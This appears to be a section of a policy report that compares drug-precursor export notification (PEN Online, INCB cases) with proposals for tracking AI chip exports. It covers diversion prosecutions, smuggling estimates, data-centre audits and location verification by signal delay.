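An exporter's customer list is valuable to its competitors. The 1988 Convention therefore allows a government that sends information to require the recipient to keep trade secrets confidential. Access to PEN Online is restricted for the same reason.

Each government names the authority that other governments should contact, so an official in India who receives an import permit from Yemen can ask the right office whether it is genuine. In 2023 India stopped nearly a tonne of pseudoephedrine bound for Yemen because the wrong office had issued the permits. In May 2024 Kenya objected to another Indian shipment, of 500 kilograms, because Kenya had not issued a permit.

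The INCB does not sell chemicals, and its 13 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. China and the United States can both send it data about their exporters without giving a rival access to all of it. Persuading either country to use a database run by the other would be much harder.

Officials also need to see that their reports lead to something. On their annual forms for 2023, only nine governments told the INCB about shipments they had stopped, and most of those shipments were stopped for administrative reasons. The INCB knew of other shipments that governments had stopped because of evidence of diversion but had not reported. Stopping a shipment without reporting it protects a government's own territory, but the same buyer can try again elsewhere.

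### A forged permit from Libya

In early January 2024, France used PEN Online to notify Libya of planned exports of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The exporter and the importer both appeared to be new to the trade. The quantities were large, and other countries had recently seen suspicious orders for Libya, so the INCB made enquiries.

Libya's authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected through PEN Online within the time France had allowed. But the French authorities had already released the goods, after receiving an email, supposedly from an official at the Libyan health ministry, saying that the order was legitimate.

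The shipment never reached Libya, and there was no record of it leaving the European Union. The INCB believes traffickers diverted it inside the EU, where sales between member states do not count as international trade and need no notification. The network had revealed the problem in time, but it failed because officials accepted an answer from outside it. A rule that only a reply through PEN Online can release a shipment early would have prevented this.

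Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Some African authorities have PEN Online accounts but rarely look at the notifications they receive. Thirteen countries have not given the INCB full details of an authority responsible for precursors, while others have three or more such authorities with overlapping duties. The INCB describes high turnover among IONICS users as one of its main challenges, because it means constantly updating contacts and training replacements.

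A notification also cannot make up for weak controls after the goods arrive. Governments tell the INCB how much of certain chemicals their lawful users need each year, to help exporters judge an order. Romania's figure for raw ephedrine rose from one tonne in 2021 to more than eight in 2022. Police then broke up a criminal group that had made at least 4.7 tonnes of methamphetamine, partly from tablets that a Romanian company had designed for easy extraction, and Romania cut its estimate to zero. The INCB thinks the company's own orders may explain the increase. If so, the traffickers had raised the figure that exporters would have used to check those orders.

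### What a chip notification would contain

A similar network for AI chips would need more information than the treaty requires for chemicals. One possible design is:

| Chemical notification | Chip notification |
|---|---|
| Exporter and importer; consignee if available | The same, but always with the consignee, the end user and the buyer's ultimate parent company |
| Name of the chemical | Chip model and total processing performance (TPP) |
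| Quantity | Number of chips and servers, with serial numbers |
| Point of entry and date of dispatch | The same, plus every transshipment point and the address of the data centre |
| Anything else agreed | US licence or exception, and the number of any earlier notification for the same goods |

Serial numbers are the main advantage chips have over chemicals. A server that arrived in Malaysia in March can be recognised when somebody tries to export it in October, whereas one kilogram of permanganate looks like any other. Data centres need a lot of power, so officials could use a data centre's address to compare an order with the site's electricity supply, which would be a better guide than an estimate from the buyer. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a megawatt can run roughly 780 of the chips, before allowing for cooling.

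The threshold could be one eight-chip server, or a TPP of about 127,000. It should apply to everything a buyer and its affiliates order in 12 months, so that buyers cannot avoid it by splitting orders, as the employer in Medellín did. The number of notifications could still be manageable. If two million chips a year crossed borders in consignments averaging 64 chips, there would be about 31,000 notifications a year, slightly fewer than PEN Online handles.

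A 15-day deadline seems reasonable. DEA's *ORCHID Notice of Transshipments or Transfers* (2026) sets the same period for listed chemicals that pass through the United States and requires a separate notice for each shipment. Chips lose value faster than chemicals, but large server orders usually take months to fill. A supplier could send most of the details when it confirms the order and add the serial numbers just before dispatch, so the notice would not normally delay an honest buyer.

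If the importing country does not reply to a notification, a first order from an unknown buyer should stay on hold, though an order from a buyer with a record of confirmed deliveries could go ahead. But unfamiliar companies are much more common in a booming industry than in the ephedrine trade. If officials treated every new data-centre company as suspicious, they would soon have too many cases to investigate properly.

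### Who would send, receive and answer

Under the chemical system, the exporting country is responsible for notifying the importing country. Many AI servers ship directly to customers from factories in Taiwan or Mexico, so the United States would often not be the notifying country, even for chips that an American company designed and American law controls. A notification network without Taiwan and Mexico would miss much of the trade, as Operation Purple would have if China had not taken part.

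Taiwan also complicates the choice of hub because it belongs to neither the United Nations nor the World Customs Organization. Neither organization could easily run a network with Taiwanese officials as full participants. BIS could set one up quickly, and already holds the licence applications. But Malaysia or the UAE would then be giving the American government a continuous record of what their companies buy, while that government promotes those companies' competitors. A small joint secretariat would take longer to set up, but importing countries would find it easier to trust.

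The hub could share warnings without showing everyone its records. The INCB is developing a tool called PING, which will check whether an importer's or exporter's location is associated with incidents in IONICS. Postal services that query it will get a traffic-light score but won't see the underlying reports. A chip hub could answer customs officers the same way, and perhaps sellers too, who now have to judge a new customer without knowing whether another seller has just turned it down.

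In most importing countries, the natural authority to answer is the one that already licenses strategic exports:

- In Malaysia, it is the Strategic Trade Secretariat in the trade ministry. The state of Johor, where companies are building many of the country's data centres, also vets applications for new ones.
- Singapore Customs enforces the law on strategic goods. The government also controls how much new data-centre capacity companies can build, so officials should know most of the large sites.
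- In the UAE, the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation would be the obvious choice. It might find some buyers awkward to question, because the chairman of G42, one of the country's largest AI companies, is also the national security adviser.
- India's Directorate General of Foreign Trade licenses strategic exports and in 2023 began requiring authorisations for imported servers, so it has experience of both directions of trade.

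These offices mostly deal with exports. To answer a notification about an import, they would need quick access to company registers, electricity suppliers and planning records, and enough staff to use them.

### Malaysia's permit rule and other existing arrangements

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving American AI chips through the country would need a permit. The ministry relied on the Strategic Trade Act 2010's catch-all provision for goods not on the official control list. An exporter who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the goods leave.

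Malaysia's notice requirement is the closest any importing country has come to a chip notification system, but it covers chips leaving the country, not those entering it. Officials may therefore not know which chips are in Malaysia until somebody applies to move them. Only the Malaysian government receives the notice, and there is no common system for passing it on to the destination country or the country that first sold the chips. The requirement did not satisfy the US government for long, since BIS extended its licence requirement to Malaysia 16 months later.

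BIS stations export control officers in several foreign cities, including Singapore, Dubai and New Delhi. They can visit buyers and talk to local officials, but they are too few to examine every shipment in a region. Customs services can also ask each other for documents under mutual assistance agreements, usually once they suspect something.

Allied governments share more than this about a few subjects. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states that coordinate export controls, tell each other when they refuse a licence for certain sensitive goods, so that a buyer can't take a rejected order to another member unnoticed. India belongs to the group, but Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE and Taiwan do not. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan have also agreed on a list of customs codes for goods, including processors, that Russia needs for its weapons. They can use the list to look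 for countries whose imports of these goods have suddenly increased.

Wassenaar members tell each other about refusals, and the Russia list helps officials spot suspicious patterns after the trade has happened. Neither gives the importing country notice before a particular shipment of servers leaves, whereas PEN Online does this for chemicals.

### Sixty-four servers for Johor

Suppose a company in Johor orders 64 servers, each with eight H200s, from a factory in Taiwan for delivery through Singapore. The 512 chips have a combined TPP of about 8.1 million, which is below BIS's limit for data centres serving Chinese companies but 64 times the proposed notification threshold. Unless the buyer has an American parent, the supplier also needs a US licence.

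Taiwan's authorities send the notification 15 days before dispatch. The hub finds no incidents involving the buyer or earlier deliveries to it. It therefore marks the order as a first purchase, and the servers stay in Taiwan until Malaysia replies. Singapore receives a copy because the cargo will change ships there.

In Malaysia, the Strategic Trade Secretariat looks up the company and asks about the electricity supply at the address, because the servers need up to 650 kilowatts. If the address is a rented office with an ordinary office connection, Malaysia objects and Taiwan holds the shipment. The hub records the incident under the names of the company and its directors. When the same people form another company and order from a factory in Mexico, officials there get a warning.

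If the building is a real data centre with enough power, Malaysia replies that it has no objection. Customs officers scan the serial numbers when the servers arrive and confirm delivery to the hub. The 1988 Convention doesn't require this confirmation. If France and Libya had confirmed deliveries this way, the missing ephedrine would have shown up as an unfinished delivery without anyone having to ask.

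Ten months later, the company sells 40 of the servers to a trader in another country. The permit rule requires it to apply to the Malaysian authorities, who send a new notification with the same serial numbers. The hub links this to the original notification, and both BIS and the next importing country can check the new buyer. The company can avoid this by describing the servers as used office computers and shipping them without applying. The hub will then still list them in Johor, and the authorities will not know they have left unless a customs officer opens a crate or an inspector visits the data centre.

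### False importers, undeclared re-exports and rented chips

The network would be most useful against fictitious buyers and shell companies. A Malaysian official can find out in a day whether an address in Johor is a data centre, which a seller in Taiwan cannot easily do. The network would also expose anyone who told one government that the chips would stay in the country and another that they would be re-exported. An exporter who re-exports without notice would run a greater risk than today, because any participating customs service that found the servers could use their serial numbers to trace the last lawful owner.

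Notifying the importing country would do little about a genuine data centre with a dishonest owner. GMP was a real company with a valid permit, and Colombian officials notified about its permanganate would probably have approved the shipment. Notification would also miss a Malaysian operator that passes every check and then sells servers within Malaysia, because domestic sales produce no notification. Smugglers who carry a few chips in their luggage would also avoid the system.

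An operator can also keep all 512 chips in Johor and rent them to a customer whom the export rules are meant to exclude. Every entry in the hub would still be correct, because the hub would record only the building that holds the chips. Chemicals have to reach a drug maker before they can be used, so a record of where they went usually covers who could use them.

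## How goods are diverted: front companies, brokers and third countries

Licences and notifications depend on the names, addresses and uses that companies declare. People who divert chemicals or chips either falsify these details or follow every rule until the goods arrive and then send them elsewhere.

### False importers, front companies and brokers

The State Department's INCSR concluded in 2002 that traffickers obtain chemicals mainly by diverting them from legitimate trade. The simplest way is to invent an importer. The Indian P-2-P that led German police to a drug ring in 1999 was addressed to a German company that did not exist. According to the International Narcotics Control Board, the shipment was due to cross several European countries on its way to Hungary, so officials in each could easily have assumed that someone else had checked the importer.

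An official can expose an invented company by checking whether it exists, but a front company is registered, may have an office, and can obtain a genuine permit, as the Venezuelan permanganate importers did. INCSR blamed importing countries for issuing permits without properly investigating how the buyer would use the chemical, and exporting countries for accepting those permits as proof of a proper investigation.

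A working business that orders more than it needs is harder to spot than a front company. Unimed Pharm Chem, a pharmaceutical company in Mexico, had official permission to import pseudoephedrine until 2005. In December 2006, officials at the port of Lázaro Cárdenas seized more than 19 tonnes of a closely related chemical the company had ordered. Three months later, police found about $205 million in cash at the Mexico City house of its owner, Zhenli Ye Gon, who denied trafficking.

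A broker in a third country can arrange a sale without handling the goods, so neither the exporting nor the importing government has premises to inspect. In the Hong Kong orders of 1999, someone had simply put the names of local intermediaries on the documents.

Free-trade zones let traders store, repack and re-export goods without the usual import formalities, so a drum of chemicals can arrive under one set of papers and leave under another. INCSR lists these zones, along with false invoices and repeated transshipment, among the ways traffickers hide a product or its final recipient. Authorities in a transit country can make this harder. By 1999 the United Arab Emirates, home to the Jebel Ali free zone, had begun sending regular notices before listed chemicals left, and the International Narcotics Control Board reported that these notices had prevented unauthorised shipments.

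Traffickers can also buy a chemical from a distributor inside a country, as in the GMP case, or steal it there, as thieves in Colombia did with acetic anhydride. They may then smuggle it to a neighbouring country. Canada did not restrict domestic sales of pseudoephedrine in 2001, and American methamphetamine makers took advantage. In January 2002, the DEA and other agencies announced that they had arrested more than 100 people for smuggling the chemical from Canada. INCSR quotes the head of the DEA as saying that within two years Canadian pseudoephedrine had become the norm in Mexican-run laboratories on the West Coast.

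### Why border checks push diversion inland

The International Narcotics Control Board described a cycle in its report for 1999. When governments exchanged information fast enough to prevent diversion from international trade, traffickers turned to domestic distributors in neighbouring countries and smuggled small quantities along remote routes. When police started catching the smugglers, traffickers often went back to international trade, this time through countries with no history of diversion.

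An international order creates records in at least two countries, where officials can object, whereas a domestic sale may leave only an invoice in the seller's files. Once officials check most exports, buying from a local distributor and driving across the border becomes safer than ordering a container under a false name. This takes more purchases and more people, any of whom may get caught, but drug makers need only small amounts of permanganate. By the ratio that investigators used in Hong Kong in 1999, one kilogram is enough to make about ten kilograms of cocaine, so a 4.6-kilogram purchase in Medellín could have been enough for about 46 kilograms.

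A fall in suspicious exports therefore does not show that traffickers are getting fewer chemicals. According to INCSR, governments stopped or seized 10 per cent of the permanganate they monitored under Operation Purple from April 1999 to September 2001. The figure for acetic anhydride was 0.14 per cent in the first seven months of Operation Topaz. INCSR attributed the lower figure to the much larger trade in acetic anhydride and the difficulty of monitoring it. Another likely reason is that heroin makers were already getting much of their supply from smugglers and thieves.

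US chip controls create a similar incentive. An exporter needs a licence to send an advanced server to China, but an American company can buy the same server for domestic use without one. A buyer can therefore order the server inside the United States and smuggle it out of the country later.

### American buyers and Asian transit points

Federal prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged four people with using a company called Janford Realtor to export Nvidia GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors said that Janford had never completed a property deal. A supplier could have discovered this by asking a few questions, but had little legal reason to question a customer in Florida.

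Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported that investigators in Operation Gatekeeper, a set of cases in Houston, had seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs and accused two men of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI firm. Prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse disguised the GPUs by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. A third man, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global had already pleaded guilty. In January 2026 Hsu was on bond awaiting sentencing, according to the US Department of Justice.

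Smugglers don't need false labels when the first leg of the journey is legal. In a Los Angeles case, the papers gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, so a customs officer would have found nothing wrong with the documents. The offence was the plan to send the goods on to China.

The same pattern appears in newer cases:

- In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips for China through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026).
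- In August, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people. EconoTimes reports the allegation that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. The accused reportedly include Nvidia employees, according to Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*.
- On 1 October, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

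In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth $390 million, alleging that they lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Fraud charges let a transit country prosecute diversion without enforcing American export law. But prosecutors need evidence of a specific lie, which is harder to find when the supplier asked no questions.

Established manufacturers have also used third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) describes how Applied Materials, an American company, sent chip-making machines to its subsidiary in South Korea for assembly and then to a restricted Chinese customer without a licence. The machines were worth about $126 million, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay the maximum legal penalty, twice their value.

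The November 2026 licence requirement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the transit countries that recur in these cases. If the chemical trade is a guide, smugglers will try other countries. Four months earlier, BIS had relaxed its rules for the United Arab Emirates, letting the government and certain companies there receive AI chips without a licence. The exemption covers only approved buyers, but BIS now depends more on them to keep the chips they receive.

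### The $2.5 billion server case

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Steven Chang and broker Willy Sun of diverting the company's servers through a firm in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

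According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had the Southeast Asian firm place orders in its own name. The firm and the defendants produced false documents to persuade Super Micro's compliance staff that the firm would use the servers itself. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the firm. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The firm bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the firm bought more servers than it could have stored or used. Chemical regulators look for the same kind of excessive order.

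Auditors sent by Super Micro in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers, which prosecutors say were non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large.

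GMP's staff may not have known where the permanganate went, but in this case the indictment accuses a senior executive of the seller of organising the diversion. If an executive who wanted the sale was helping to write the buyer's answers, asking the buyer better questions would not have helped.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is a harder case because it is a real cloud business. It took its present name in March 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

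The difference of 50,000 chips is much too large to dismiss as a counting error. It does not prove smuggling, because some of the chips may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit.

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and federal agents visited Megaspeed the following month. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. As of 11 November 2026, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The next day, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang was stepping down as chief executive, after a controversy about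 his links to a former Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's business in China.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing the chips after Nvidia refused to sell to it. Megaspeed may have bought them from a server maker, since it had previously bought from one, Aivres, as well as from Nvidia. A chip designer's blacklist works only if the companies that build and resell servers follow it too.

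### How many chips reached China

Prosecutors know only about the smuggling that is discovered, so researchers have tried to estimate the rest. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies buy large numbers directly and re-export some of them. The researchers based the number of companies and the size of their orders on press reports, then ran the model many times with different values. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

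Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI computing, used two methods and covered 2024 and 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents, which convert different chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same speed on 8-bit numbers. The first calculation starts from known cases and works roughly like this:

Smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

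The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If 60 per cent of those chips reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the true total is about 680,000. It would be 1.7 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 210,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI considers all these rates possible and uses about 25 per cent as its median, partly because that is a typical detection rate for tax evasion. It expects investigators to detect more chip smuggling than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier sales.

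The other calculation draws on reporters' interviews with chip dealers in China. It multiplies the likely number of dealers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

Known cases give a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the dealer figures 700,000. Epoch AI combines them into an estimate of about 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its results compare with earlier ones as follows, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

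| H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Uses the CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates share much of their evidence, so they don't independently confirm each other. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures, and so did Epoch AI for its dealer calculation. The low end of Epoch AI's combined range is also higher than the low end from either of its methods alone, because averaging lets errors in one method offset errors in the other. That reasoning is less convincing when both methods include the same smuggling case.

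Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the H100-equivalents in known cases. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the total would fall by about 111,000. Epoch AI's estimates include the possibility that none of them went to China. The estimates are good evidence that smuggling involves at least tens of thousands of chips, but they do not show whether it supplies a tenth of China's AI compute or half. They also exclude chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

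### Chemicals and chips compared

| | Potassium permanganate | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value per kilogram | About $2.50 in GMP's small sales | About $3,000 in an order that CNAS describes |
| Useful quantity | 1 kg for about 10 kg of cocaine | 8 chips to run many models; 2,048 to train DeepSeek's V3 |
| Makers | Six manufacturing countries replied to a UN survey in 2000 | Nvidia had over 90 per cent of data-centre GPU design; many firms build servers |
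| Serial numbers | None on the chemical | On chips and servers |
| Power, cooling and support | None | About 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, plus cooling and repairs |
| Share of trade diverted | Unknown; INCSR figures show 10 per cent of monitored weight stopped or seized, 1999–2001 | About 3 per cent of world AI compute by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate |
| Final buyer | A hidden laboratory | Often a company or university that operates openly in China |

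The permanganate price is based on the assumption that all 55 of GMP's small invoices were for 4.6 kilograms. The chip figure comes from a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $400,000 for each eight-chip server, which weighs about 130 kilograms.

Chips are worth more than a thousand times as much per kilogram as permanganate, so a smuggler can easily afford air freight, a rented office and several sets of false papers. This makes chips harder to catch at a border. But a bank can notice a $120 million transfer for chips much more easily than a payment of a few hundred dollars for permanganate.

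How easily diverted goods can be hidden depends more on their quantity than on their type. One server is about as easy to hide as a few drums of precursor chemicals. Training V3 took the equivalent of 256 servers, which would weigh about 33 tonnes and draw more than 2.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. A buyer who wants that many has to place large orders or find many small sellers, and both leave evidence.

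Having few chip designers should help prevent diversion, because a designer can warn all its customers about a particular buyer. Megaspeed's later imports show how resellers can weaken this advantage. How easily a refused buyer can try again depends more on the many companies that build and sell servers than on Nvidia.

Serial numbers help investigators trace a seized server, but they are less useful for proving that a server is still where it should be. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee cites reporting that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before inspections.

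Checking a buyer's power supply is of little use once a server is in China, because electricity companies there have no reason to tell BIS about their customers. Smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's normal support, but independent workshops in China repair them.

The shares of trade diverted do not show which control allows more diversion, because the permanganate figure covers shipments that governments stopped, many of which may have been legitimate, while the chip figure is an estimate of what got through. Epoch AI's full range is equivalent to roughly 1 to 7 per cent of world compute.

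Chip diversion differs most from precursor diversion in its final buyers. A cocaine laboratory has to hide from the police in every country, and permanganate found there is evidence of a crime. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise, and CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) draws on procurement records to describe purchases by universities under US restrictions. The Lui case allegedly involved sales to the Chinese government. Journalists can therefore find diverted chips more easily than diverted chemicals, but American officials cannot seize the chips or question the people using them.

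### Does smuggling make chip controls futile?

Critics of the controls can point out that smuggled chips may already provide a third of China's AI compute, and that the top of Epoch AI's range is more than half. The enforcement budget is also small compared with smugglers' profits. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

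Supporters reply that controls can slow a rival without stopping every shipment, because they make chips more expensive and delay their arrival. The case for drug precursor controls rests on the same argument, since few people expect them to end cocaine production.

The evidence on how much smuggling raises chip prices is mixed. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, but in another the markup was only 28 per cent. A large technology company can pay such prices if it wants the chips badly enough. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Low rents may reflect subsidies or empty data centres, but they are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

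The argument that the controls delay access to chips is weaker. According to Epoch AI, the Super Micro indictment dates the start of the diversion of Nvidia's B200 chips to April 2025, only a few months after Nvidia began shipping them in volume. The controls had delayed the best available chip by less than a year for a customer with the right contacts.

The limit on quantity is a better argument for the controls. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, then China had only about 9 per cent of the world total, even with smuggling. Chinese developers had reason to want more. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which it knew the hardware, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. To make up the difference, smugglers would need many more networks as large as the one in the Super Micro case, and investigators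 are most likely to notice orders of that size.

Smuggling therefore weakens the controls, but they can still limit how much compute a large country accumulates. They would do little to stop a small group that needs a single server, because dozens of dealers in China could supply one from stock even if the country's largest companies were short of chips.

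## Checking where an item is after delivery

An AI chip works for years, whereas a waterworks uses up the potassium permanganate it buys within a few months, leaving nothing to inspect. Inspectors can therefore return to a data centre many times to check whether a chip is still there, and may notice that it has gone even if all its papers were in order when it arrived.

### Flow control and stock control

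Operation Purple used flow control, which means tracking goods as they move between holders. Stock control means knowing who holds how much at a given moment. Chemical regulators rely mostly on flow control because lawful users keep using up the stock. But article 12 of the 1988 Convention allows some stock control, in that governments may prevent manufacturers and distributors from accumulating more of a listed chemical than their normal business needs.

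One sum connects the two:

Closing stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers − retirements

Transfers are sales and other handovers. Retirements are whatever leaves the stock without going to anyone else, such as a chemical the holder uses or spills, or a chip that fails. An inspector calculates from the records what the closing stock should be, then counts what is there. A shortfall means something left without a record. A surplus is also suspicious, because the firm may have bought goods off the books or recorded sales that never happened.

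For an imaginary chemical distributor and an imaginary data centre, a year's account might look like this:

| | Distributor (kg of permanganate) | Data centre (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Receipts | 20,000 | 2,048 |
| Transfers | 24,500 | 512 |
| Retirements | 100 | 50 |
| Expected closing stock | 7,400 | 11,486 |
| Inspector's count | 6,900 | 10,974 |
| Gap | 500 | 512 |

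The distributor's missing 500 kilograms is 2 per cent of what it sold. Inaccurate scales might explain the gap, but by the ratio investigators used in Hong Kong, that amount is enough for about five tonnes of cocaine. Chips can be counted exactly, so measurement error can't explain why a data centre is missing 512 of them, or 64 full servers.

The operator could claim that the missing chips broke. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so the 50 in the table are plausible but another 512 are not. The rate is based on only about five replacements a year, and chips in other data centres may fail more often. But the inspector can ask to see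 the broken chips, whereas a waterworks cannot produce the permanganate it has used, so an auditor has to compare its purchases with the amount of water it treated.

The same calculation shows why the Megaspeed case attracted attention. Normal failures among the company's 136,000 imported GPUs would explain a loss of only about 600 a year, not 50,000.

DEA investigators make this kind of comparison, which they call an accountability audit, when they inspect chemical distributors. But a balanced account does not prove that a firm's customers are honest. GMP issued invoices for its 4.6-kilogram sales, so its stock could have matched its books even if the names on the invoices were false.

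### Visits to data centres

BIS checks on exported goods through end-use visits, in which an officer goes to the buyer's premises to confirm that the goods are there and being used as promised. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. If each made two visits a week, they could make about 1,200 a year for all the dual-use goods the United States exports. BIS has asked for money to station 40 more officers abroad in 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Even with those officers, it would have to concentrate on the riskiest buyers.

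An officer also needs to know how many chips should be in the building. Licence applications and export filings show BIS how many chips a buyer has ordered or received over time, but not how many it still has. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres that BIS has approved as validated end users must keep them and report twice a year. For most other buyers, BIS does not know how many chips have been transferred or retired.

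They propose that the company send its inventory, serial numbers and a plan of the racks before each visit. Inspectors would then check a random sample, test whether the machines work and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. They would also check the identity of the people showing them around. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm while inspectors looked at replica servers. The best protection against replicas is to make a running chip identify itself with its internal cryptographic key, which a replica with the correct label cannot do.

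Video inspections are cheaper than visits. An auditor can choose a rack at random, so that staff cannot prepare, and ask them to open it on camera. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre.

### A registry, and asking for a chip back

A central registry would give inspectors a list to check chips against. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, suggests in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the registry record each chip's serial number, its buyer and the place or country where the buyer installed it. The notification hub described earlier could collect much of this, but owners would also have to report domestic sales and failed chips.

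Resellers would be the hardest part of the trade to cover. Only a few large distributors handle Nvidia's chips, but they supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that BIS would need help from resellers and foreign governments to record re-exports, and might not get it everywhere.

With a registry, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would examine each chip and return it. BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. If a fraction *f* of a large fleet is missing and BIS asks for *n* chips, the chance that it asks for at least one missing chip is:

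1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of the chips are missing, 30 random requests have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and BIS would need about 300 requests to reach 95 per cent. These figures hardly depend on the size of the fleet, so random requests suit very large data centres particularly well.

The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country, but a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours, so someone who had moved the chips to his own site in China might get one back in time. This would be much harder if he had sold them to a stranger.

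### How signal delay limits distance

A chip can also help prove its location without anyone touching it. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

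Maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark, because a signal in fibre could not travel farther and back in that time. The chip may be much closer, since cables bend and equipment along the route adds delay. Each landmark gives a circle of possible locations, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

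IAPS illustrates this with measured delays between cities. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, so the chip is within 933 kilometres of Osaka. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 kilometres away. If the owner secretly sells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 kilometres. Officials can then no longer rule out China and should ask the owner for an explanation, although the chip could still be in Tokyo, which is also within that distance.

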